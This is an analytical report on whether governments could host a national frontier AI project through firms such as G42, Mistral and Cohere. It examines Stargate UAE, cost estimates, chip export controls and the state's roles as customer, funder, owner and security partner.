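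Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster near Abu Dhabi, is much larger. It is the first phase of a campus meant to reach 5 GW. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. When the partners announced it in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Khazna, an Emirati data centre company in the G42 group, is responsible for the buildings.

The first 200 MW of the UAE-US AI campus was close to ready in autumn 2026, but there was no confirmation that any of it was live. In May, the Emirati ambassador to Washington said the first advanced chips had arrived in the UAE (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August, a Khazna executive said that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed, that workers were installing equipment inside, and that customers would get the space before the end of the year (Khaleej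 Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). On 27 October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that the first 200 MW was still expected in 2026 but that progress was unclear. Capacity beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

War has also complicated the plan. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video the next month. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the 5 GW campus into a network of smaller sites, some underground and with air defences. Splitting a large training run across sites is harder because data takes longer to travel between them. Meta's method of giving each group of chips its own copy of the model would help, since the groups exchange data less often, but Meta used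 it between neighbouring buildings. Sites many kilometres apart would need further engineering, and each would need its own grid connection and cooling.

If the first 200 MW opens on time, Abu Dhabi will have over four times the power planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel. G42 can claim skill in getting it built, having secured land, electricity and equipment and kept construction going through a war. The state also plans power stations and data centres together, so the UAE can add power faster than most places. A national frontier project would need all of this, most of which Mistral and Cohere have to buy from others.

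Hosting doesn't count as training experience, however. OpenAI and Oracle will decide how to divide a model across the chips, when to save checkpoints and how to trace a calculation error to a faulty machine, and they will keep the records of what went wrong. The site may not host large training runs. The ambassador said it could serve roughly half the world's population, which suggests running finished models for users. If a chip fails while serving users, the system can send requests to another machine, so the operators rarely have to deal with the disruption that chip failures cause in training.

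A company that leases out data centres can learn to run the clusters inside them. CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner, and AI laboratories came to rent computing power from it because its staff took on scheduling, monitoring and repairs. G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, could do the same work for Emirati researchers on chips that G42 controls. To learn it at Stargate UAE, G42's engineers would need to take over some of the work of running OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI has little reason to let them while Oracle is there to do it.

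## What scaling would cost in money, people and chips

A large cluster is only part of the budget for a national frontier project. Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, itemised such a budget in his June 2026 essay and arrived at roughly $500 billion over four years. He expects governments, starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, to pay most of it. He says he is no expert on chips or data centres and trusts those figures only to the right order of magnitude.

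The table sets his figures beside what other sources, or his own inputs, imply. A dash means there is no good check.

| Item | Leicht's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million chips, installed | $275–300 billion | about $245 billion before any premium |
| Electricity | $3 billion | $6–8 billion |
| Grid and power plants | $10 billion | – |
| Early rented compute | $25 billion | 20 months of one large American cluster |
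| Buying existing firms | $25 billion | about $52 billion for Mistral and Cohere |
| Staff | $65 billion | about $56 billion |
| Foreign AI agents, first 18 months | $3 billion | – |
| Holding political support | $80 billion | – |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

### Checking the estimate

More than half the money goes on chips and the buildings around them. Leicht assumes 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips drawing 5–6 GW. That power figure looks too low. Nvidia rates each chip at up to 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's total power is 2.44 times that of its chips, because the rest of each server, the network and the cooling need power too. Three million chips would then need nearly 9 GW. The servers alone would draw about 5.5 GW, so Leicht may have mistaken server power for the total.

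His price estimate is better supported. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $242 billion for this project. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, put the cost at $5.9 million per rack of 72 chips, which comes to $246 billion. Leicht adds a premium because the project would be new to building at this scale and would be buying in a crowded market. A premium of 10 to 25% seems fair. Newer chips will cost more per gigawatt, but each does more work, so the project would need fewer. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects the Vera Rubin generation to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt (Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*).

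The figure of 3 million chips is a guess, and most of the total depends on it. Leicht takes it from the planned build-up of one major American laboratory, reasoning that a national project would serve fewer customers but do more research. In computing speed, 3 million Blackwells equal about 7.5 million older H100s. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025, and thought the largest single training run of late 2027 might use 2.5 million.

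Leicht underestimates electricity by a larger proportion than any other cost, though the sum is small. He budgets $3–4 billion for four years of power, but the finished project would spend that much each year at the American prices and typical usage that Epoch AI assumes. If the project adds chips at a steady pace, the four-year bill would be about double his figure, and European industrial power usually costs more than American.

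Leicht's total also covers only four years, by which time the chips will be ageing. Epoch AI's model puts the cost of a 1 GW data centre at about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. A project of the size Leicht proposes would therefore need around $50 billion a year just to maintain its computing power, and over $80 billion if its servers were obsolete after three years. That would make revenue urgent, but his total leaves out the subsidy he expects the finished laboratory to need while it looks for customers.

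Leicht's staff budget mistakenly allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year, whose salaries would total only $3–4.8 billion over four years. He also budgets $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff and $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving American laboratories. The $40 billion works out at $3.3 million a year per person because he assumes the project must pay in cash what American firms pay in stock.

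Leicht meant the $25 billion for buying existing firms to cover roughly half the sector, but the figure has become outdated since June. By the end of October, investors valued Mistral at over €21 billion and Cohere at about €24 billion, so $25 billion would now buy roughly one of them.

Leicht includes $80 billion for political support, which has no market price. The money would pay for cheaper electricity for households and industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and direct payments to people the project harms. He calls this, in effect, a package of bribes. A finance ministry might leave it out, since some governments are considering such spending anyway, which would lower the total to between $406 billion and $431 billion.

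The errors partly cancel out, so $500 billion, or $125 billion a year, is still the right order of magnitude if one accepts the figure of 3 million chips. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. The European Commission's June package aims for almost the same total as Leicht, but over ten years and across chips, cloud and software as well as AI.

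### What a fast follower would spend

Single training runs cost far less than this. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the two-month, 10 MW run behind Mistral's Large 4 would cost roughly $14 million, and perhaps double for a company without a giant operator's buying power. But Mistral also had to own the cluster. At the roughly $60,000 a chip it paid for its next 13,800 chips, the cluster's 3,800 chips would cost about $230 million.

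A follower benefits twice from waiting. The leader's runs were cheaper a year ago, and better methods have since reduced the compute needed to reach the same quality. If the cost of a leading run grows by a factor g each year, the compute needed for a fixed quality falls by a factor e each year, and the follower trails by t years, then

follower's run ÷ leader's current run = 1 / (g × e)^t

Woodward and Rogoyski put g between 2 and 3.5. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given quality halved about every eight months, which makes e about 2.8. A follower one year behind would then spend between a tenth and a sixth of the cost of the leader's current run, and a follower six months behind would spend between a third and two-fifths.

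Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on about an eleventh of the compute, while the formula allows for a saving of only 40% at the same quality. Either the estimate of GPT-5's compute is too high or followers gain a lot from published methods and distillation, and probably both.

As long as the follower's lag stays the same, its costs grow as fast as the leader's. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $8 billion at Bernstein's price and could do roughly as much computation in two months as xAI used for Grok 4. Including electricity and 300 well-paid researchers, the project might cost $11–12 billion over four years, about a fortieth of Leicht's figure. But the cluster would keep the project in a follower's position for a year or two, after which it would need a much larger one.

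Leicht thinks even this would be a waste of money for solving the problem that governments worry about. He argues that a second-rate model wouldn't help if Washington locked up the best ones, and that importing is cheaper if it doesn't. But this covers only the two extremes. In June the US government cut off Anthropic's newest models and left the older ones running, as Leicht acknowledges in a joke about researchers switching back to Opus. If it cut off everything, a hospital or tax office would be far better off with a model seven months old than with none. His argument is stronger for cyber defence, because the best open model trailed far behind on full exploits.

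### What the firms have

Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion in five rounds since June 2023, based on the sum of figures from Orrick (2026), a law firm that advises it. It had raised €1.1 billion of this by June 2024, when it closed the round that paid for Large 4's chips. It has also borrowed €723 million ($830 million) from seven banks, according to Techzine. The rounds and the loan total about $7.6 billion, which would pay for three weeks of Leicht's project.

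Samsung Electronics led Mistral's €3 billion round of September 2026, with an EU-backed fund and the American investor PSG Equity as co-leads. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists research and training compute, infrastructure for customers, sales and foreign expansion as uses for the money. Even if Mistral spent the whole round on installed Nvidia Blackwell chips, it would get only about 43,000.

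Mistral's revenue is growing quickly from a small base. In July, The Decoder's *Microsoft and Mistral strike multi-billion-dollar deal to build AI infrastructure across Europe* put it at an annual rate above $400 million. In September, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, chief financial officer Johan Bergqvist said Mistral was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue (roughly, the latest month's subscriptions times twelve) by the end of the year. Revenue would have to more than double in five months to reach that, and the forecast came from a company that had just finished raising money.

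In July, Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, though it did not join the September funding round. The deal helps Mistral finance machines before they are built. But it also commits thousands of Vera Rubin chips to Microsoft's own AI development and cloud services, so Mistral can't use them for its training runs.

Cohere may soon have as much. On 29 October Cohere (2026) announced the first close of a round that could reach C$7 billion (about €4.7 billion), led by the Schwarz companies with the Canadian government and Nvidia among the investors. The total is a target, and the company has not said how much investors have committed. It reported that recurring revenue grew 165% over the year to the third quarter, but did not give the amount. It had reported about $240 million at the end of 2025, so the new figure must be below about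 $640 million. Cohere's chief financial officer said the money would go partly on computing power to train "frontier‑level enterprise models", a narrower aim than a general-purpose frontier model. dpa's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* describes the combination with Aleph Alpha as in effect a takeover, so the German and Canadian candidates now share one budget.

G42 discloses little about its finances, but it has the richest backers. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, and Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds together manage well over $1.5 trillion by most estimates. Of the governments backing candidate firms, only Abu Dhabi's could therefore conceivably fund Leicht's project alone. It probably doesn't want to, because its AI investment company, MGX, already owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, and the project would compete with both.

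The two leading American laboratories are much larger. Reuters reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In late September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion, but that figure is uncertain because an August report put it at just over $40 billion. Anthropic also raised $65 billion in a single round in May, nearly ten times all the equity Mistral had raised by September. Customers pay for much of the American laboratories' next models, while Mistral and Cohere still depend on investors.

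### People

Leicht reckons that his figure of 3,000 technical staff is lower than the number the leading American laboratories employ. Firms close behind the frontier have managed with a small fraction of that. DeepSeek's report on V3 credits about 200 people, Cohere's on Command A more than 200, and Mistral's on Magistral about 100. These lists include some annotators and managers and omit others, so they are rough headcounts. Still, they suggest that a fast follower needs a few hundred people who have done this work before, and that Leicht's figure applies to a project that wants to lead.

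Those few hundred people are hard to keep. Devendra Chaplot, one of Mistral's early researchers, left for the American start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI hired three senior researchers from Google DeepMind in late 2024 to open a Zurich office, and Meta hired all three the following summer. Some people go the other way. Joelle Pineau, who had led Meta's fundamental AI research, joined Cohere in 2025.

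Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's *AI Index*, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in 2025 alone. This helps companies recruiting in Paris or Toronto, but less than it seems, because the figure leaves out researchers who join an American laboratory's London or Zurich office.

Money alone would probably not bring many expatriates home. Europeans who leave OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies list their shares may forfeit stock that has risen sharply in value, so Leicht's $10 billion for such losses, about $3 million per person, looks low. In September both companies were planning to list. A listing would change that within a year or so, because staff could sell shares they already own and would have less financial reason to stay. A national project might therefore pay less to recruit them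 in 2027 or 2028.

Leicht puts more weight on leadership. He would first recruit a few respected researchers from the participating countries, guarantee their independence, and let them hire the rest, because researchers judge a laboratory by its leaders' taste in research and their freedom to act on it. Researchers also want chips. Aidan Gomez told dpa that Cohere's new funding round was a signal to talent about the company's ambitions. Arthur Mensch told European leaders in Dublin on 13 November that Europe already has the talent and technology to lead, and now needs speed, money and coordination, according to AFP's *IA* (2026). Mensch has an interest in saying this, and much of that talent works for American companies.

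The June directive gave foreign researchers in the US another reason to leave. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees until a second letter exempted them two weeks later, and a French or Canadian researcher in San Francisco might reasonably wonder whether another directive will cover them.

Recruiting early also matters because much of a recruit's value lies in knowing what works at their last laboratory, and Leicht expects that benefit to shrink as laboratories wall off their teams and use AI agents for more of the work. He describes such hiring as somewhat legal industrial espionage, and a state-backed project would be an obvious target for trade-secret lawsuits, which American laboratories already bring against each other.

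### Why all of them buy American chips

Outside China, all the candidates that have named the chips they used for a large from-scratch training run chose Nvidia's, except Inception, which used chips from Cerebras, another American firm. AMD and Google, the other main suppliers, are also American. Engineers know Nvidia's software, most published training methods are written for it, and no European company sells a chip for training at this scale.

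Huawei is the only serious alternative. Its largest server system costs about $8 million and is nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but uses much more power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. Abu Dhabi might accept the higher electricity bill, but supply is a harder problem. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Since May 2025, Washington has also warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world may break American export rules, so a buyer could lose access to Nvidia's chips as well.

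The UAE has needed US licences to buy advanced American chips since 2023. G42, an Emirati company, sold its Chinese holdings and removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. That is over nine times the number Mistral used for Large 4, so a sizeable Emirati training run is legally possible, though the department can refuse further orders.

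France and Canada face no such conditions now, but US law allows them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips and capped sales to a middle group that included some EU members. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the underlying powers remain. Commerce could send Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to one named customer, much as it wrote to Anthropic in June.

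Chips already installed would keep running after such a letter, but the project would lose its next order and possibly software updates and repairs. American companies might also have to stop renting it computing power or selling it coding agents. A follower stuck with the same cluster for a year would fall behind quickly while the leader doubles or triples its spending.

Leicht doubts that Washington would restrict frontier models yet allow unlimited chip sales to a project meant to replace them. He thinks allies could fare worse than China, because American officials worry that cutting China off will push it to build its own chip industry. His main hope rests on Nvidia, which wants many large customers and has influence in the White House. That hope has weakened since June. AFP reports that Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia since its founding and cultivated its ties with the administration,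 had to step down on 12 November.

### The lithography lever

The US also depends on Europe for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Leicht proposes that if the US stopped selling chips to the project, the participating countries would withhold these machines, certain raw materials and, if Asian countries joined, memory chips. He aims the threat mainly at Nvidia, which would have to lobby for the sales to continue. To meet the demand, Washington would only have to leave the trade alone.

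The threat would work slowly because factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona already have many of these machines. Withholding new ones would limit the factories' expansion a year or more later, and the project would run short of chips much sooner. Refusing to service the installed machines would do damage faster, but it would also hurt the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips, including the chips for the project itself. Withholding memory would also work faster, because every new AI chip needs it. But South Korea makes most of the memory, and Leicht himself doubts that Seoul would reliably join because it depends on American protection.

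The US could also retaliate with its own export controls. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so US export rules can apply to the machines themselves. Because the Dutch government issues the export licences, the Netherlands and ASML would bear most of the consequences of a policy that others had chosen. Samsung, Mistral's newest large shareholder, is among ASML's biggest customers and would also be harmed. Leicht adds that Washington could offer individual members data centres or exemptions in return for leaving the coalition, or threaten their trade and security ties.

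He calls the plan highly risky and accepts that if the lever is used to protect the project, it can't be used for anything else, such as securing guaranteed access to American models. The plan would be more credible if the project held a year's supply of chips in reserve, because the threat would then have time to work. At the scale he proposes, that means buying roughly $70 billion of hardware and buildings a year early.

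## The government as customer, funder, owner and security partner

A host firm that needs public money and government help to get chips will end up close to the state. The government can buy the firm's products, fund its work, hold shares in it, or rely on it for defence and intelligence. Governments with a national AI company usually do several of these at once.

### What each role offers and how it fails

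| Role | What the firm gets | What the state gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Revenue, and orders that banks will lend against | Working products and some say in their design | Officials buy a weaker product to help the firm, or promise orders that never come |
| Funder | Money for work no customer will pay for yet | Promised research, jobs or data centres | The firm spends the money without results |
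| Owner | Capital it never has to repay | A share of the profits, perhaps a veto | Ministers direct the firm for political reasons |
| Security partner | Sensitive contracts, and protection from spies and hostile buyers | A model it can use for classified work | Foreign customers leave, and secrecy hides poor results |

An anchor customer is a buyer, often a government, that commits early to large purchases so that a supplier can finance growth. If a ministry agreed to pay €100 million a year for five years, and the firm spent half of that on delivering the service, a bank charging 8% interest could lend about €200 million against the other half. The bank would not lend against a letter saying only that the ministry hopes to work with the firm. At the price Mistral paid for its latest chips, €200 million would buy about 3,800 of them, as many as Mistral used to train Large 4.

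Funders usually pay in stages and check progress in between. But officials can count jobs and buildings much more easily than they can judge a training run, so a firm might meet every target without producing a better model.

Owning shares can give a state little control over a company. A state with 5% of the shares receives 5% of the profits, but the other shareholders can outvote it on everything unless it has negotiated special rights.

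A firm that does security work can lose customers abroad, who may come to distrust its home government as Europeans now distrust Washington. *Cohere and Mistral see the upside* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Mistral and Cohere both sell themselves as neither American nor Chinese, but that each has a sizeable share of its staff and business in the United States. Letting customers run the models on their own hardware reduces their worry, because the developer can't see the data or switch the system off.

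The roles can also conflict. Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada says Ottawa is coming to own, fund, buy from and regulate the same firms (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). An official who rejects Cohere's product or fines the company can now reduce the value of the government's shares.

### France and Mistral

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. It lets all the armed forces, the ministry's other departments and public research bodies such as the atomic energy commission order Mistral's models, software and services. These run on French infrastructure so that the ministry keeps control of its data. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement.

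A framework agreement sets the terms on which departments may place orders, and the ministry did not announce how much it would spend. The deal therefore matters more as an endorsement than as a source of funding. The ministry was already a customer, as Hemmadi listed it among Mistral's clients in October 2025.

Other public bodies buy from Mistral, including the national employment agency. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a plan to bring AI from Mistral and the German software company SAP into their public administrations, with a binding agreement due by mid-2026. President Emmanuel Macron has called the heads of large French companies to urge them to buy from Mistral. "State marketing is good marketing," Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Hemmadi. But Macron leaves office in May 2027, and his successor may not do the same.

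The French state is a customer of Mistral and a small shareholder through Bpifrance, the state investment bank, which has invested in the company since its first funding round in 2023. Bpifrance was also one of the seven banks behind Mistral's 2026 loan for chips, and is a partner with Mistral and Abu Dhabi's MGX in the planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris.

In return, the ministry can insist on where the models it uses run and who may see its data, and Bpifrance can expect repayment of its loan. Neither can tell Mistral to start a larger training run or to keep its next chips for a national project. Mistral has already promised thousands of new chips to Microsoft, and Bpifrance, as a minority shareholder, could not have blocked this by voting. In an emergency, French law lets the government requisition goods and services, which might give it the use of a data centre. Requisition would be a poor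 way to run a laboratory, because researchers who object could resign.

France has also struggled to separate its roles as regulator and supporter of AI companies. Cédric O, digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and argued publicly against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for these models. O's advocacy alone hardly explains their position, since Germany had its own company, Aleph Alpha, to protect. But both the French and German governments were helping to write rules for companies they wanted to succeed.

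### Cohere, Canada and Germany

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger in April 2026 with the support of the Canadian and German governments. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that they signed the agreement on 16 September. The merged company will keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre. Samuel Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's co-founder, will be chief research officer, and Ilhan Scheer, its co-chief executive, will be chief operating officer.

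The merger needed regulators' approval when the companies signed it, and they expected to complete it by the end of the year. In mid-November it was "in the final stages of completion", according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). On 27 November the German investor article *Cohere und Aleph Alpha* (2026) still described Cohere as Aleph Alpha's future owner, so the deal had probably not closed.

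On 29 October the Canadian government committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere's funding round. In return, by 2030 Cohere will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It will also keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, invest in research partnerships, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026).

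None of these commitments sets a standard for how good Cohere's models must be. The computing commitment comes closest. If Cohere spent all C$1.7 billion on installed chips at the price Mistral paid, it would get about 22,000 chips, more than Mistral plans to have at its French site. But Cohere could also keep its promise by spending the money on rented capacity or on serving customers.

The C$1.6 billion stake is large for Canada, but at a valuation of C$35.7 billion it is only about 4.5% of the company. Canadian company law generally requires two thirds of the votes for a merger or a sale of the whole business, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block one. At that valuation, a third would cost about C$12 billion.

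Ottawa's influence over Cohere depends on terms it has not disclosed. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, says the investment provides "a seat at the table", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*, but that could mean a board seat or just regular meetings. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the state corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose its terms. Opposition MPs want to know how large the stake is, what influence comes with it, and what happens if someone buys Cohere.

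Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, asked why the government was needed at all, since good terms should have attracted enough private money. Private investors were due to provide more than three quarters of the round. Solomon's answer is that the government's stakes are meant to stop promising companies from leaving, after Canada lost the chip designers Taalas and Tenstorrent. This is a reasonable argument, since a private fund would sell to the highest American bidder. But if that is the purpose, the undisclosed terms on a sale are the most important part of the deal.

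On 26 November the German digital ministry confirmed that the federal government would take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic €1. dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* reports that the stake carries extensive special rights. The ministry described them as governance guarantees that protect digital sovereignty, and said Cohere had committed to securing jobs, research and investment in Germany. The government is considering a larger stake.

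Berlin may have got more control for one euro than Ottawa will for C$1.6 billion, though neither government has published the full terms. It probably helped that German law lets the government review non-EU buyers' purchases of sensitive technology companies, so Berlin could ask for guarantees before the merger went through. Ottawa might have made similar demands as a condition of its funding.

Germany has also promised to be an anchor customer. Since it was planning to buy from Mistral as well, each company may get a smaller order than it expects.

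Canada's purchases from Cohere started small, and the company could not have borrowed much against them. In 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, which a senior official described to a parliamentary committee as a "signalling mechanism", adding that any purchases would follow separately (transcript on openparliament.ca). The innovation department uses a tool, running partly on a Cohere model, that summarises parliamentary committee meetings. The Logic obtained an internal memo estimating that the tool would save staff 520 hours a year, about a third of one person's working time.

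As government purchases grow, it will matter more who decides on them. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney chose Patrick Pichette, a former Google finance chief, to run Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that is meant to use the government's purchasing power to support Canadian technology companies. Pichette had been on Cohere's board and a partner at Inovia Capital, a Cohere investor. In November 2025, while still a director, he urged the government to make Cohere a national champion.

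Patrick Pichette told MPs that he had left the board, had no part in Inovia's latest investment, and would put his Inovia holdings into a blind trust (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). His chief operating officer will handle anything that involves Cohere. The Conservatives want a parliamentary ethics investigation. Western Standard's *Conservatives seek ethics probe into Carney's $1.6 billion AI deal* quotes the MP Dan Mazier calling the arrangement "self-dealing", and reports his claim that Cohere won a federal contract five days after Pichette's submission. The timing is awkward but doesn't prove that Pichette influenced the award.

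A mid-sized country has few people who understand both frontier AI and large budgets, and many of them have worked for or invested in its national AI company. If one of them becomes a government official, recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but it also means that the government's most experienced technology buyer has no say over its most important AI supplier.

### The UAE and G42

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs MGX, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (the emirate's largest sovereign fund) and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sits on that council. Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, owns part of G42.

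The government is also a substantial customer. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi announced that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) by 2027 on digital services and AI across its administration. G42 and Microsoft have a contract to build the cloud system for this programme.

The same small group of people therefore fills all four roles. They can decide quickly, without most of the bargaining that occupies Ottawa and Berlin, and a dispute between ministries is unlikely to leave a project without power or land. However, no one in the government is well placed to say that the company is failing, because its chairman also oversees much of the money and the policy. Abu Dhabi could more easily stop funding a French laboratory that missed its targets than stop funding its own company.

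G42's closeness to the state has already affected its reputation abroad. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American officials considered ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, an Emirati spying tool. The app's makers denied this. A European ministry would probably hesitate to put confidential files into a G42 system, however good the model was.

G42 is also less independent of the United States than its ownership suggests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board in 2024, when Microsoft invested in the company. If G42 ran a national frontier project, American officials would also check how the project used its hardware, under the terms of its chip licences.

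### What must exist before a firm can host a project

A government would need at least seven things in place before it entrusted a national frontier project to a company:

- **Cleared staff.** The state must have vetted the people who can reach the complete model or defence data. Vetting takes months, and many researchers at all three companies are foreigners, so the project should keep this group small.
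- **Agreed custody of model weights.** The contract must settle who holds copies of the model, who may release it, and whether the state can run it without the firm. Copies of the training data, code and saved checkpoints matter as well, because another team would need them to build the next version.
- **Rules on change of ownership.** The firm and its investors must know in advance which sales the state will refuse.
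- **Secure sites.** The project needs data centres where outsiders, including the landlord's other customers, can't reach its machines.
- **Multi-year funding.** Parliament must commit money beyond the next budget and, ideally, the next election.
- **A named official with authority.** One person must be able to approve spending, settle disputes between ministries and stop the project.
- **Audit rights.** The state must be able to inspect accounts, computing logs and test results, and must have people who can understand them.

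The table marks what each pair had in place by late November 2026, judging by what is public.

| Condition | France and Mistral | Canada, Germany and Cohere | UAE and G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Possibly, for defence work | No public sign | Possibly, under the state's own rules |
| Custody of weights | Partly: anyone can download Large 4 | No public agreement | No public agreement |
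| Ownership rules | General law | General law, Cohere's promises and Germany's special rights | Informally, through Sheikh Tahnoon |
| Secure sites | Partly: the ministry's own systems | No: Cohere rents its training capacity | Partly: sites exist, but Iran has threatened one |
| Multi-year funding | No | Partly: Canada's staged payments | Money available, but not committed |
| Named official | No | No | Yes |
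| Audit rights | Not beyond ordinary contracts and shareholdings | Partly: reports on jobs and investment | Partly, but for the United States |

None of the pairs of government and company is ready. The UAE mainly lacks rules, while France and Canada lack a person in charge. In France, the armed forces ministry, the economy ministry and Bpifrance each deal with Mistral separately. In Canada, a minister, a state corporation and the new buying agency share the work, and two German ministries are also involved.

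Custody is the easiest condition for France to meet. Mistral publishes the weights of its main models, so the government already has a copy of Large 4 that nobody can withdraw. Publication wouldn't work for a model the government wanted to keep secret, and it doesn't provide the training data or checkpoints. Cohere also publishes some of its models, including Command A+, but Ottawa has not announced any right to a copy of what it funds.

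Funding is by far the most expensive item. Canada's full C$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion) is only a tenth of the estimated four-year cost of a modest follower project with 100,000 chips. Most of the other items are contractual and legal matters that a determined government could settle within a year at little cost. The best time to settle them is before the first payment, when the firm has more reason to agree.

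### A foreign bid halfway through

Suppose that two years into a four-year project, the host company has trained one good model and is about to start a larger run. An American technology company then offers to buy the host for twice its last valuation.

If the host is Mistral, the offer would be about €42 billion. A buyer from outside the EU would need the French economy minister's approval to take control of a company doing sensitive AI work. In 2020 France blocked the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment, and a European investment firm bought Photonis the next year. The state could therefore almost certainly prevent the sale.

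But the refusal would cost Mistral's shareholders a €21 billion gain, and future investors would pay less for shares they couldn't sell to the highest bidder. If the government had announced its rule at the start, investors would have allowed for it in the price. Announcing it during a bid would make it harder for the host to raise private funding in the project's last two years, when it would need the most money.

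The American company could also hire the staff without buying any shares. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of the start-up Inflection and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Britain's competition regulator ruled that this was a merger under British law, but then approved it. Such regulators assess whether a deal reduces competition, so their review would not protect a national project, and no law could reasonably stop French researchers from resigning.

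The contract would need to give the state its own copy of everything required to continue training, and the right to give that copy to another firm. It would also need to include bonuses that researchers lose if they leave before the project ends. The state would need audit rights too, because officials who have never seen the training records wouldn't know if some were missing. Even with all the files, a new team would lose months learning how the previous team worked.

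**If the host is Cohere**, its published promises would give little protection. An American owner could keep Cohere incorporated and headquartered in Canada, as Google kept DeepMind in London, and could even honour the commitments on jobs and computing. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, promised in April that the company would "always" have its headquarters in Canada (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere will 'always' remain headquartered in Canada, Pineau says*), but she did not say that it would always be independent.

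Canada's cabinet could still block the purchase on national security grounds. But the government would also be selling its own shares, which would now be worth C$3.2 billion if it had paid the full C$1.6 billion. A finance minister with a deficit might be too willing to accept the buyer as friendly. Germany would judge the sale separately, and its special rights may cover only German jobs and research. The bidder could try to divide the two governments by offering Germany a new data centre. To prevent that, the two governments would have to agree beforehand that either one can refuse a sale.

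**If the host is G42**, nobody could buy it against Sheikh Tahnoon's wishes, but he might agree to a sale, or close the project in return for something the UAE wants more. G42 has already given up its Chinese holdings to win American investment and chips. If other countries had joined the project, they would need a treaty and their own copies of the model, because a shareholder agreement wouldn't protect them from a decision by the Emirati state.

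In all three cases the bidder would set a deadline, perhaps a few weeks away, and researchers would start taking calls from recruiters as soon as the news leaked. The government would need someone who could refuse the offer, guarantee salaries and release the next payment, all within a week. Only the UAE clearly has such a person, who also chairs the company for sale.

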